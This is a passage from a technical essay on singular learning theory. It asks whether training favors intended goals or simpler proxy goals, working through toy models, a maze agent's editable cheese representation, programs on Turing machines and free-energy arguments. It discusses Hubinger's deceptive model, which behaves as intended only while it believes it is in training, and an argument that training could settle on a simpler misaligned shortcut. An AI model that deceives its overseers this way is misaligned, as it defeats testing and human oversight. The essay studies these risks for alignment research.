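In these cases one could separate the goals by changing the situation, but training cannot separate them if the distinguishing situations never occur. If two goals call for the same outputs on every training input, all parameters that give those outputs belong to a single set of optimal parameters. The training loss is the same throughout this set, so it does not distinguish networks that seek the cheese from networks that seek the corner. The local learning coefficient may vary within the set, but it need not change where the networks switch from seeking one to seeking the other.

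One remedy is to replace the training loss with a loss that measures changes in behavior. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose one for a related reason. They want to count the ways a network's weights can vary while it computes the same function, and the training loss is a poor guide to this when the network is not perfect. Two networks may make different mistakes and have the same average error. So they choose a reference network with weights w* and define the behavioral loss of any other weights w as

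B(w) = average over x in D of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²,

where f_w(x) is the output on input x and D is a set of inputs. The reference network always has zero loss, even if its training had not finished. They chose squared error arbitrarily and suggest KL divergence for language models. Since matching a network's outputs is a stricter requirement than matching its average error, they conclude that the learning coefficient computed from B is at least as high as the one computed from the training loss.

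Bushnaq and colleagues use the training data as D, so their loss can't separate goals that produce the same behavior in training. A corner-seeker would have zero behavioral loss relative to a cheese-seeker. To separate the two, D has to include inputs on which the goals disagree. The formula allows this, because B compares two networks and requires no correct answers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) similarly distinguishes a neighborhood of low loss, which requires inputs with correct outputs, from a neighborhood of low KL divergence from the trained network, which requires only inputs. It describes the second as a much stronger constraint on behavior, with a volume that should be easier to estimate.

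### A model with two features

A model with two weights, a and b, is small enough to work out completely. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

f(x₁, x₂) = a²x₁ + b·x₂.

The intended goal is to output x₁, which the model does when a = 1 or a = −1 and b = 0. The proxy goal is to output x₂, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. In training, x₁ and x₂ are always the same number x, with mean square 1, and the target is x as well. The model's error is then (a² + b − 1)x, so its excess loss is

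L = (a² + b − 1)².

The loss is zero along the curve b = 1 − a², which passes through the proxy solution and both copies of the intended solution. The models between these solutions output a²x₁ + (1 − a²)x₂, a mixture of the two features. Replacing the coordinate b with u = a² + b − 1 is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The loss becomes u², so the learning coefficient is 1/2 at every point of the curve. By this measure, the intended solution and the proxy are equally complex.

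Now let x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the behavioral loss relative to a model with weights a₀ and b₀. The outputs differ by (a² − a₀²)x₁ + (b − b₀)x₂. On squaring and averaging, the product term disappears because the features are independent, which leaves

B = (a² − a₀²)² + (b − b₀)².

At the intended solution with a₀ = 1, write a = 1 + s for a small s. Then a² − 1 is approximately 2s, and B is approximately 4s² + b². The points with B below ε fill an ellipse of area πε/2, so the coefficient is 1. The solution with a₀ = −1 gives the same result. At the proxy,

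B = a⁴ + (b − 1)².

Here b can vary by about ε^(1/2), but a can vary by about ε^(1/4), which is much more when ε is small. The area is about 3.5·ε^(3/4) and the coefficient is 3/4. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines the coefficient by how much volume remains when one halves an already tiny tolerance. Here 50% of the area remains around the intended solution and about 59% around the proxy. (Letting only one of the weights vary would give different coefficients again.)

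The proxy is simpler in this sense because a enters the model as a square, so changing a has little effect on a² near a = 0 and a larger effect near a = 1. The training loss does not reflect this difference, because x₁ = x₂ throughout training and a change in b can compensate for any change in a. The ranking of the two goals therefore depends entirely on inputs where the features differ, which never occur in training.

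The two coefficients alone are not enough to predict which solution a learner is likely to find. Suppose also that the prior is flat over a rectangle containing the relevant part of the curve. Models with nearly zero training loss lie in the strip −h < a² + b − 1 < h, where h is small. This strip has vertical height 2h at every value of a, so as h shrinks, the weight of any piece of the curve is proportional to the range of a that it covers. More training data of the same kind narrows the strip but does not shift weight along it, because the training loss depends only on a² + b.

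On the curve, b = 1 − a². Substituting this into B gives a behavioral loss of 2a⁴ relative to the proxy and 2(1 − a²)² relative to the intended solution. For a tolerance ε, the models near the proxy are those with

|a| < (ε/2)^(1/4),

and the models near the intended solution are those with

|a² − 1| < (ε/2)^(1/2).

At ε = 0.01, a model is near the proxy if a is between −0.266 and 0.266, a range of length 0.532. It is near an intended solution if the absolute value of a is between 0.964 and 1.035, a total length of 0.1415 across both signs. The proxy is therefore favored by about 3.8 to 1. At ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.1682 for the proxy and 0.01414 for the intended solutions, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

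| | Intended solution | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a = ±1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Output | x₁ | x₂ |
| Coefficient of the training loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coefficient of the behavioral loss | 1 | 3/4 |
| Range of a among training optima, ε = 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Range of a among training optima, ε = 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.17 |

For small tolerances the ratio is close to (2/ε)^(1/4). The exponent 1/4 is the difference between the two behavioral coefficients, so the coefficients determine how the ratio changes with the tolerance, but not its value at any particular tolerance. At ε = 1/2, where the two sets of models just touch, the ratio is only about 1.4. As ε goes to zero, the ratio grows without limit while both sets shrink to nothing. If a can be anywhere between −2 and 2, about 83% of the training optima are near neither solution at a tolerance of 0.01. At 0.0001 the figure is above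 95%, so reporting only that the proxy is 12 times as likely as the intended goal would leave out the most common outcome, a model that mixes the features.

Changing the inputs used for the comparison also changes the odds. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being independent, B gains the term 1.8(a² − a₀²)(b − b₀), and models on the curve differ less from one another. At ε = 0.01, the ratio falls from 3.8 to about 2.1. The coefficients remain 1 and 3/4 for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. At a correlation of 1, the comparison uses only inputs like those in training, and both coefficients drop to 1/2.

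The ranking depends just as much on the architecture. If the square is on b instead, so that the model is a·x₁ + b²·x₂, the intended solution becomes the simpler one.

Another problem with assigning the value 3/4 to the proxy goal is that it holds only at exactly a = 0. A model with a = 0.1 and b = 0.99 outputs 0.01·x₁ + 0.99·x₂, which for most purposes is the proxy. But the behavioral loss relative to this model rises quadratically in both directions, and its coefficient is 1, the same as for the intended solution. The extra room around a = 0 still exists, but a tolerance much smaller than 0.0001 excludes it. A trained model would practically never have a exactly equal to zero, so the learning coefficient, which is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, would not distinguish the goals in almost every actual case.

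Bushnaq and colleagues propose a version that does not take the limit. If V(ε) is the volume with behavioral loss below ε, they define

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε),

which is the exponent that one would read off from the volumes near that particular tolerance. For the model with a = 0.1, it is near 3/4 when ε is well above 0.0001 and approaches 1 when ε is well below it. They consider the choice of tolerance an open problem. One of their suggestions is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and use a tolerance similar to the variation between them. That may work when D is the training data and all the networks have learned the same thing. It would not work well for comparing goals on wider inputs, because some of the variation between runs might come from their having learned different goals, and a tolerance that large would treat those goals as one.

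## Can a goal be identified with the way a network computes?

Designers may be unable to create the situations in which two goals would lead to different behavior. Hubinger's deceptive model behaves as its designers intend while it predicts that it is still in training, so it might pass every test anyone can stage. An alternative to comparing behavior is to count two networks as having the same goal when the same kind of internal computation produces their behavior.

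More ordinary cases also motivate this mechanistic rule. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) suggest that measuring whether a network has memorized its training data or found a general solution would help predict its behavior on unfamiliar data.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. Suppose a model with weights u and v multiplies its input x by u and then twice by v, and the correct output is always 0. Its loss is proportional to u²v⁴, one of the functions in the earlier table of examples. A model with u = 0 multiplies by zero at the first step, and a model with v = 0 does so at the two later steps. Both output 0 for every input, so any behavioral rule puts them in the same set. But away from the point where both weights are zero, the local learning coefficient is 1/2 for a model with u =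 0 and 1/4 for a model with v = 0. A mechanistic rule could put the two kinds of model in separate sets, each with its own coefficient.

Such a rule would assign to each algorithm A the set

M(A) = { w : the network with weights w carries out A }.

To identify a goal with the way a network computes, one has to say which algorithms count as having that goal and how to check that a network runs one of them.

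### What a goal inside a network might be

One candidate is a represented target, an internal quantity that stands for a place or outcome toward which the rest of the network moves the agent. Changing the represented location must change where the agent goes. The representation isn't enough by itself, since a mouse that avoids cheese also has to track where the cheese is.

In Hubinger's more demanding picture, the model searches, and its goal is the rule it uses to score outcomes. At the other extreme, an agent might have only heuristics, such as "go up and right where the way is open" and "turn toward cheese that looks close". It could collect a lot of cheese even if no part of the network could be identified as its goal. An agent that heads for a represented location without comparing routes has a goal if representing a target is enough, but not if a goal requires search.

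### A maze agent whose target can be edited

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for an internal representation of a target in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right, and in some mazes it reached neither.

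Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese or the corner. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two fork at some square. Always guessing the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should not matter to an agent that plans the shortest route around the walls. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and they are cautious about its role, but they suspect it influences the agent. If so, the agent behaves more like one with a heuristic about nearby cheese than like one that searches over routes.

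They then examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each position in a grid corresponds to a position in the maze. They picked out by eye 11 grids whose high values followed the cheese when it moved. When they set a single number in one of these grids, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

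Another test replaced the values in all 11 grids with values from a different maze. If the grids represent only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The grids therefore affect the agent mainly by representing the cheese's location, but they also affect it in other ways.

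The contrast was smaller when Mini and colleagues averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes. The probabilities of the agent's actions changed by 0.88% on average if the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and by 1.26% if they drew the other maze without regard to where its cheese was. They concede that this contrast is weaker than one would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, but add that an average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

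Their control over the agent was also incomplete. Editing the grids worked best for targets close to the path toward the top right. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 grids, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see it, but adding it had no effect.

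I would call this good evidence for a represented target that influences where the agent goes.

Knowing that the network represents a location leaves open how its later layers turn that location into moves, which they might do by searching or by following simple rules. The network also complicates the map from goals to parameters, because the same weights produce a tendency to move toward the cheese and a tendency to move toward the corner, and the maze determines which is stronger. A rule that classifies networks by mechanism would put this one in both the cheese-seeking set and the corner-seeking set, and a learning coefficient computed at its weights would cover both mechanisms.

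### Programs as points in a smooth space

The maze network is a poor place to check whether the learning coefficient reflects how something computes, because nobody has a full account of its algorithm. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study Turing machines whose algorithms are known exactly. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table with three entries for every combination of symbol and state: the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal Turing machine reads such a table from a separate tape and carries it out.

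A learning coefficient requires a space that allows small changes, but one table cannot be changed gradually into another. Murfet and Troiani create such a space by allowing reading errors. They replace each entry of the table with a probability distribution over possible entries, and the universal machine draws a new sample each time it needs the entry. Ordinary programs are the corners of this space, where every probability is 0 or 1. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows. Each row has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the movement, so the space has 30 dimensions. All programs with these symbols and states have tables of the same length.

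Suppose the task is to answer yes or no to each input x. Murfet and Troiani define

H(w) = average over x of P(wrong answer to x, given w)².

Near a correct program, H stays within constant factors of the KL divergence, as long as the answers include a little noise so that no probability is exactly zero. The two functions therefore have the same learning coefficient. H is zero at a correct program because the program never gives a wrong answer. H is also an average of squares, so its slope is zero there too, and every correct program is a critical point of H. The singularity in the paper's title is the shape of H around such a point.

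This shape depends on what the program does with each entry. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i leads to a wrong answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani show that

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x).

If a misreading never causes a wrong answer by itself, H does not curve in that direction. A program might first sort its inputs into two groups and then use separate instructions for each. An error in the instructions for one group cannot affect the other group, so for every input at least one of the two counts is zero. The matrix of second derivatives then has a block of zeros, which reflects the branching in the program.

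One example is a program that accepts a string if it contains an A, run for two steps on six inputs of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible types of misreading, 24 never cause a wrong answer on their own. The other six produce only four curved directions, because some of their effects are proportional to each other, whereas a regular model would curve in all 30. The two extra flat directions are only formal, since following them from the program would make a probability negative. One of the four curved directions corresponds to the entry that keeps the machine in its accepting state once it has found an A, where one would expect an error to cause wrong answers.

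Murfet and Troiani also consider a second program for the same task, which earlier researchers had found by random sampling. They compare the two programs in only one direction, where both have a coefficient of 1/2. This comparison therefore doesn't provide an example of programs that behave alike but differ in complexity, though their result on error correction does.

### Why error correction lowers the coefficient

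Let w be the probability of misreading one particular entry, and suppose every other entry is free of errors. If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of this entry, a wrong answer requires at least s + 1 of them. For small w, the probability of a wrong answer is then at most a constant times w^(s+1). Squaring this gives an H of at most a constant times w^(2s+2), so the values of w with H below ε extend at least to a multiple of ε^(1/(2s+2)). The coefficient for this entry is therefore at most

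1 / (2(s + 1)).

With no error correction, s is 0 and the bound is the usual 1/2. If the program tolerates one misreading, s is 1 and the bound is 1/4. A looser version of the argument shows only that H starts at order s + 2, which gives a bound of 1/(s + 2), or 1/3 when s is 1.

Majority voting is a simple way to tolerate errors. Suppose one program reads a crucial entry once, while another reads it three times and uses the majority value. If each reading is independently wrong with probability w, the second program gives a wrong answer only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³.

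| Readings of the entry | Misreadings tolerated | Chance of a wrong answer, small w | Coefficient | Largest w with H below 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | w | 1/2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | about 3w² | 1/4 | about 0.006 |
| 5 | 2 | about 10w³ | 1/6 | about 0.02 |

All three programs give the same answers when there are no errors, and their tables can be the same length if the voting uses rows that would otherwise be idle. The program that votes among five readings is the simplest by the learning coefficient, even though it takes the most steps and most people would call it the most complicated. It would not count as simpler under Carlsmith's re-writing simplicity, which depends on the length of the program.

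The example assumes that the voting itself is free of errors. In a real program, the voting instructions are also entries that the machine might misread, and they could add more to the total coefficient than the voting removes. The program also cannot correct a misreading of the entry that determines its final state, because no later step remains. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove their bound only for a chosen set of possible errors. If the set contains k types of error and the program tolerates any C of them in total, the coefficient of the restricted model is at most k/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless types in the program that looks for an A, this gives 6, half of what it would be without error correction. They do not claim that error correction lowers the coefficient of a whole program.

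### Description length without a programming language

The learning coefficient does measure a description length, but the description is in terms of a network's weights and not the lines of a program. Urdshals and colleagues show this with a two-part code. A sender who wants to transmit n pieces of data first sends a probability distribution and then sends the data in a code adapted to that distribution. Both sides know the network's architecture, so the sender can choose from a finite list of distributions that the network can produce. The cost of naming the distribution p is

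log [ volume of the parameter space / volume of the weights that produce p to within ε ].

A distribution that more weight settings produce gets a shorter name. A finer list with a smaller ε allows a closer match to the data, but it makes every name longer. The best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n. The volume in the denominator shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so the name costs about λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the excess length of the whole message, compared with a code based on the true distribution, is

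λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded,

where m is the multiplicity. Each tenfold increase in the data adds about 3.3 bits per unit of λ. If one solution has a coefficient of 100 and another has 80, the difference grows by about 66 bits with every tenfold increase.

Experiments on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also tested whether the estimated coefficient tracks practical compression. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing their weights at lower precision, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to compare models, though it does not show what the models compute.

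The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution and that the data are independent draws from it. For questions about goals, the second assumption is a serious restriction, because a goal that differs from the intended one typically shows itself when the situations change. *From SLT to AIT*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, derives a bound that does without it. A Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a finite region of parameter space, predicts a label for each input, and then sees the correct label. Let w* be any setting of the weights, and let V(w*, ε) be the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every input. Measured in bits, the bound is

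learner's total error ≤ total error of w* + nε + log₂ [ volume of the prior region / V(w*, ε) ].

The learner's prediction is an average over all weights, so it gives the observed labels at least as much probability as the matching weights alone contribute. The matching weights' share of the average is V(w*, ε) divided by the total volume, and each of them loses at most ε more per label than w*. This holds wherever the inputs come from, even if they change abruptly halfway through.

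In the mouse example, a learner can have a small total error and still expect corner-seeking at first. Suppose it predicts the moves of a cheese-seeker, and the last term of the bound is 1,000 bits for a network that predicts them correctly. Over a million predictions, this term adds an average of at most 0.001 bits per prediction. But the bound limits only the total, so the learner can make nearly all of its errors in the first mazes where the cheese has moved. It would also need to see the correct moves in those mazes to improve.

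Unlike the volume behind the learning coefficient, the volume in this bound requires a match on every input, or at least on every input that might occur, rather than a good average on the training distribution. It also keeps ε at a fixed positive value. The essay leaves open whether this volume shrinks as a power of ε, and whether the sampling methods for the learning coefficient could estimate it.

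Both of these description lengths group weights by what the network outputs. If two mechanisms produce the same distribution, they share a name in the two-part code and their volumes add. Such a code can measure how many bits it takes to specify a behavior, but the receiver cannot determine from it which mechanism produced that behavior.

### From programs to networks

The results on Turing machines show that the learning coefficient can depend on an algorithm as well as on its outputs. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that this extends to neural networks, but the results don't establish whether the dependence would be informative there. A misread instruction has a definite meaning, whereas a small change to one weight of a network may not correspond to any step of an algorithm.

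Even for programs, the geometry depends on how they are run. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the result instead of carrying out the steps. Errors in the skipped steps then have no effect, so the geometry doesn't reflect their structure. They doubt that any program has a single natural geometry. *From SLT to AIT* raises the related question of whether a uniform prior over a network's weights resembles a uniform prior over short programs. Its author expects that a universal machine can simulate any network with a modest increase in description length. The converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures, and the essay leaves open which architectures would make it true. Until this is settled, we can't assume that a goal with a short program occupies a large volume of a network's weight space.

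A mechanism may also occupy many separate regions of parameter space. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, moves the network to a different point but leaves the computation unchanged. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. The resulting regions all have the same learning coefficient, and if they do not overlap, their total volume is 3,628,800 times that of one region. This lowers the free energy by about 15 regardless of the amount of data, and the reduction cancels in a comparison if the rival mechanism has just as many copies. It is harder to decide whether two regions realize the same mechanism when no such symmetry relates them. For example, two networks might track the cheese in different layers, or one might use a single grid where another uses eleven. Whether they carry out the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of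 the algorithm is, and their learning coefficients may differ.

There is also no agreed test for whether a region contains a goal. Researchers have causal tests for parts of networks, and Ji and colleagues apply some to circuits in Pythia-1B, but the results are a matter of degree. In the maze network, the replacement taken from a maze with different cheese changed the agent's move in 40% of cases, and there is no established threshold for whether that is enough to call the 11 grids its cheese-seeking goal. These tests also rely on behavior, because they involve editing the network and observing what the agent does. Someone still has to choose the mazes and the tolerance, as with the behavioral map.

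The behavioral map has the advantage that anyone can apply it once they have made those choices. It suits an argument like Hubinger's, which is about the simplest model of each kind, whatever its mechanism. It is less suited to a particular trained network, which may use a different mechanism and have a higher coefficient. Knowing the mechanism can also give a reason to expect certain behavior in untested mazes. One can combine the two approaches. For example, if the maze agent responds to straight-line distance, one can add mazes in which the cheese is just behind a wall but a long walk away, and compute the behavioral loss on those too.

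## Which of two regions does learning favor?

Suppose a rule assigns a region of parameter space to each of two goals. A Bayesian learner's odds of one region over the other equal the ratio of their weights Z, the integrals of exp(−n·Lₙ(w))φ(w) defined earlier. Watanabe's free energy formula approximates each weight using the region's lowest loss and its learning coefficient.

The formula follows from the law for shrinking volumes. Let u be the lowest-loss point in a region U, or the most degenerate such point if there are several, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(u) be the excess loss at w. If we ignore the difference between the average loss on n samples and its expected value, then

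Z(U) ≈ e^(−n·L(u)) · ∫ over U of e^(−n·K(w)) φ(w) dw.

The factor e^(−n·K(w)) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it. The integral is therefore roughly proportional to the volume of the points with excess loss below 1/n, which shrinks like n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F(U) = −log Z(U) = n·Lₙ(u) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded.

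Watanabe's proof also handles the random differences between Lₙ and L, which this sketch leaves out. For a second region V with best point v, subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds:

log [P(U)/P(V)] = n·(L(v) − L(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u))·log n + lower-order terms.

The effect of a difference in loss grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, while the effect of a difference in learning coefficient grows only in proportion to log n. With enough data, learning always favors the region with the lower loss, but the amount of data needed can be large.

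### A simple misaligned region and a complex aligned one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this formula to argue that training could produce a misaligned model even if the training data specify the intended behavior perfectly. They imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one way of behaving, so the aligned solution v has the lowest loss of all. A shortcut u that complies on most training inputs has a slightly higher loss, but it may need fewer effective parameters and so have a lower coefficient. The posterior then favors the shortcut's region as long as

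n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (L(u) − L(v)).

For example, suppose the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01 per sample, so the aligned model gives a typical training example about 1% more probability. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and learning favors the two regions equally at n ≈ 9,118.

| n | Shortcut's extra loss, 0.01·n | Aligned model's extra complexity, 10·log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
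| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | about 5 × 10^25 to 1 for the shortcut |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85.2 | about 2 × 10^15 to 1 for the shortcut |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91.0 | about 3 to 1 for the shortcut |
| 9,500 | 95 | 91.6 | about 30 to 1 for the aligned model |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for the aligned model |

The switch is abrupt because the odds are exponential in the free energy. Near the threshold, about 260 more samples multiply the odds for the aligned model by ten.

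A loss gap of 0.01 could arise if the two models agree on 99% of the examples and the aligned one gives 2.7 times as much probability to the right answer on the rest. About 91 of the first 9,118 examples would then distinguish the models. If only one example in 1,000 did so, the threshold would rise to about 117,000 examples. The learner would need only about 117 distinguishing examples, up from 91, but nearly thirteen times as much data to get them. These thresholds are averages. The number of distinguishing examples among 9,118 typically varies by nine or ten between datasets, enough to move the point where learning switches regions by about 1,000 examples either way.

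The labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are stipulated. The formula does not require the shortcut to have the lower coefficient, and if the intended solution had both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, the two main terms would favor it at every n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves give an example of small transformers trained on regression problems, where the simpler solution generalizes and the more complex one has memorized the training tasks.

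The formula also requires that the random variation in the measured difference between two nearby parameters' losses shrink along with the true difference. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the formula for reinforcement learning. They show that a natural assumption about the environment guarantees their form of this condition at the best solutions, but that one has to check it separately at a degenerate local minimum with a higher loss. A misaligned shortcut of the kind described here would be at such a minimum.

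### When the losses are equal

If the cheese is always in the corner, an optimal corner-seeker and an optimal cheese-seeker have the same loss, so the term proportional to n disappears. The odds in favor of the simpler region then grow as n raised to the difference between the coefficients, and more data of the same kind therefore strengthens the preference for that region.

The strength of the preference depends heavily on the gap between the coefficients. If they differ by 10, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by ten billion. If they differ by 1/4, it multiplies the odds by less than 1.8, and a tenfold increase in the odds requires 10,000 times as much data. The model with loss u²v⁴ has a gap of 1/4 between its two ways of outputting 0 for every input, so the posterior shifts from one mechanism to the other as the data grows, without any change in behavior. *Patterning* (2026),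 which is about choosing training data to shape a model's internal structure, describes the local learning coefficient as determining which algorithm the posterior favors among solutions of equal loss.

When the coefficients are equal too, the region with the higher multiplicity is favored by a factor that grows as a power of log n. If the multiplicities also match, the odds settle at a value that depends on the constant terms, including how much prior probability lies near each solution and how many copies of it there are. This happened in the two-feature example, where more data left the odds unchanged.

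Constant terms can matter even when the loss and the coefficient differ. In the numerical example above, the log-odds in favor of the shortcut peak at about 59, when n = 1,000. A prior that favored the aligned region by a factor of more than e^59 would remove the misaligned stage. A prior that favored the shortcut by 10 to 1 would delay the switch by about 260 examples.

### A switch that can be predicted and observed

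The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, but the argument about the shortcut concerns finite n. Murfet told Filan that the unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted switches even in toy models. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested for these switches in a network with 18 parameters. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six.

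Each of the six inputs has a bias and two weights, and the weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In the good solutions, the arrows form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, whereas a pentagon ignores one. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.0482 versus 0.0687) but a higher coefficient (8.5 versus 7). The pentagon is simpler because the ignored input's two weights and bias can vary without affecting the loss. Each of these three parameters would otherwise add 1/2 to the coefficient.

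Using these four numbers alone, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 445. But the experiment used a prior that favors small weights, and the hexagon needs larger ones. Chen and colleagues estimated that this adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy, which moves the predicted switch to n = 601. They then sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each of several sample sizes and sorted the samples by the shape of their arrows. The switch appeared between 600 and 700. This agreement is good evidence for the formula in this model, but leaving out the prior would have made the prediction about a quarter too low. Below n = 400 they found the samples hard to classify, and they advise against reading much into the comparison there.

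It is much less clear that the formula works for large networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says that for any fixed network the formula is accurate once n is large enough, but that with finite data the errors could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. Murfet considers this an empirical question that remains open for models and datasets of the size used in language modeling.

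### From the posterior to gradient descent

Real training also uses stochastic gradient descent in place of the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Khan and Rue have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, so the two may be closer than they look. But the argument about alignment requires, more specifically, that training pass through regions in an order similar to the one the posterior follows as n grows.

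Chen and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. It holds that whenever training jumps from one region to another, the posterior also switches between the same two regions at some sample size. In their toy model, the loss during training stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly as the weights move from one polygon or variant of a polygon to another. The estimated learning coefficient rises at each drop. They observed eight kinds of jump, and their free energy calculations suggest a matching switch for six. For the other two, the switch would occur at sample sizes so small that minor errors in the coefficients or constants could change the answer.

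Even if the hypothesis is true, a switch in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training, because a barrier of high loss may separate the two regions. For example, Chen and colleagues never saw training switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they used 1,000 examples, well above the 601 at which the posterior should begin to favor the hexagon. If a misaligned shortcut were like the pentagon, training might stay at the shortcut long after the posterior had begun to favor the aligned solution.

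It also isn't obvious what n should correspond to during training. Elliott and colleagues take it to be the number of episodes used so far (the batch size times the number of steps), and they use the theory only to generate qualitative predictions to test.

A result in Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, may explain why noisy training would move toward lower coefficients among solutions of equal loss. The paper studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. The loss u²v⁴ is a special case of its main example. Suppose training starts on the line u = 0, where the coefficient is 1/2. The valley of low loss around this line has a width proportional to 1/v², so it widens as v approaches zero, and random steps tend to carry the weights toward the wider part. The average drift is proportional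 to 1/v, so it strengthens along the way. Eventually the weights reach the line v = 0, where the coefficient is 1/4, and they stay on it.

Larsson derives a similar picture for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals a power series around each point. The weights wander through the set of lowest loss toward ever lower coefficients, until they reach the lowest they can without leaving the set. He has not proved that the training process converges to this motion. The result also excludes networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, because their losses are not analytic. It doesn't cover noise that varies with direction, as noise in stochastic gradient descent generally does. The result supports the argument about equal losses more than the one about the shortcut, because the shortcut has a higher loss than the aligned solution and so lies outside the set Larsson studies.

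### Simple weights and simple functions

Skalse's central objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is that a low learning coefficient might not correspond to anything we would call a simple function, even if gradient descent did follow the posterior. He accepts the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent because he thinks the evidence supports it, although one commenter considers it a more serious gap than most people realize. Skalse argues that the theory ranks settings of the weights, but which functions learning favors depends on the prior and on the parameter–function map, which assigns to each setting the function it computes. He finds very little about either in the theory.

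Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. Each of the five coefficients is a product of separate parameters, and the constant term has the most parameters in its product. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both perfectly fit a single data point, x = 1 and y = 1. Skalse argues that the parameters for x⁴ have the lower learning coefficient because they can vary in more ways without changing the function, even though the constant function looks like the more sensible guess.

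An exact calculation gives a weaker result. On varied inputs, the behavioral loss is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in the polynomial's five coefficients. Each square adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, whether the corresponding product should be 1 or 0, so every polynomial in the model has a learning coefficient of 5/2. However, the multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the volume of weights that match x⁴ to within ε is larger than the volume that match the constant, by a factor that grows as the fourth power of log(1/ε). The model therefore favors x⁴ for small ε, but by much less than a difference in the learning coefficient would imply.

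This does not answer the objection, because other models, such as the blend of a simple function with a lookup table, do reverse the order outright. Murfet concedes in his reply that one can build such models, but says the learning coefficient was never meant to measure the complexity of a function by itself. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch, whereas the learning coefficient measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right, which depends on the model.

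Murfet also separates two questions about why networks do well on new data. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can do well at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, because the expected error on new data from the training distribution is about λ/n, and λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the problems people give them. Murfet agrees that the theory does not yet answer this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. The missing answer matters even more for rival goals, because the error formula covers only situations like those in training, where both goals may do equally well.

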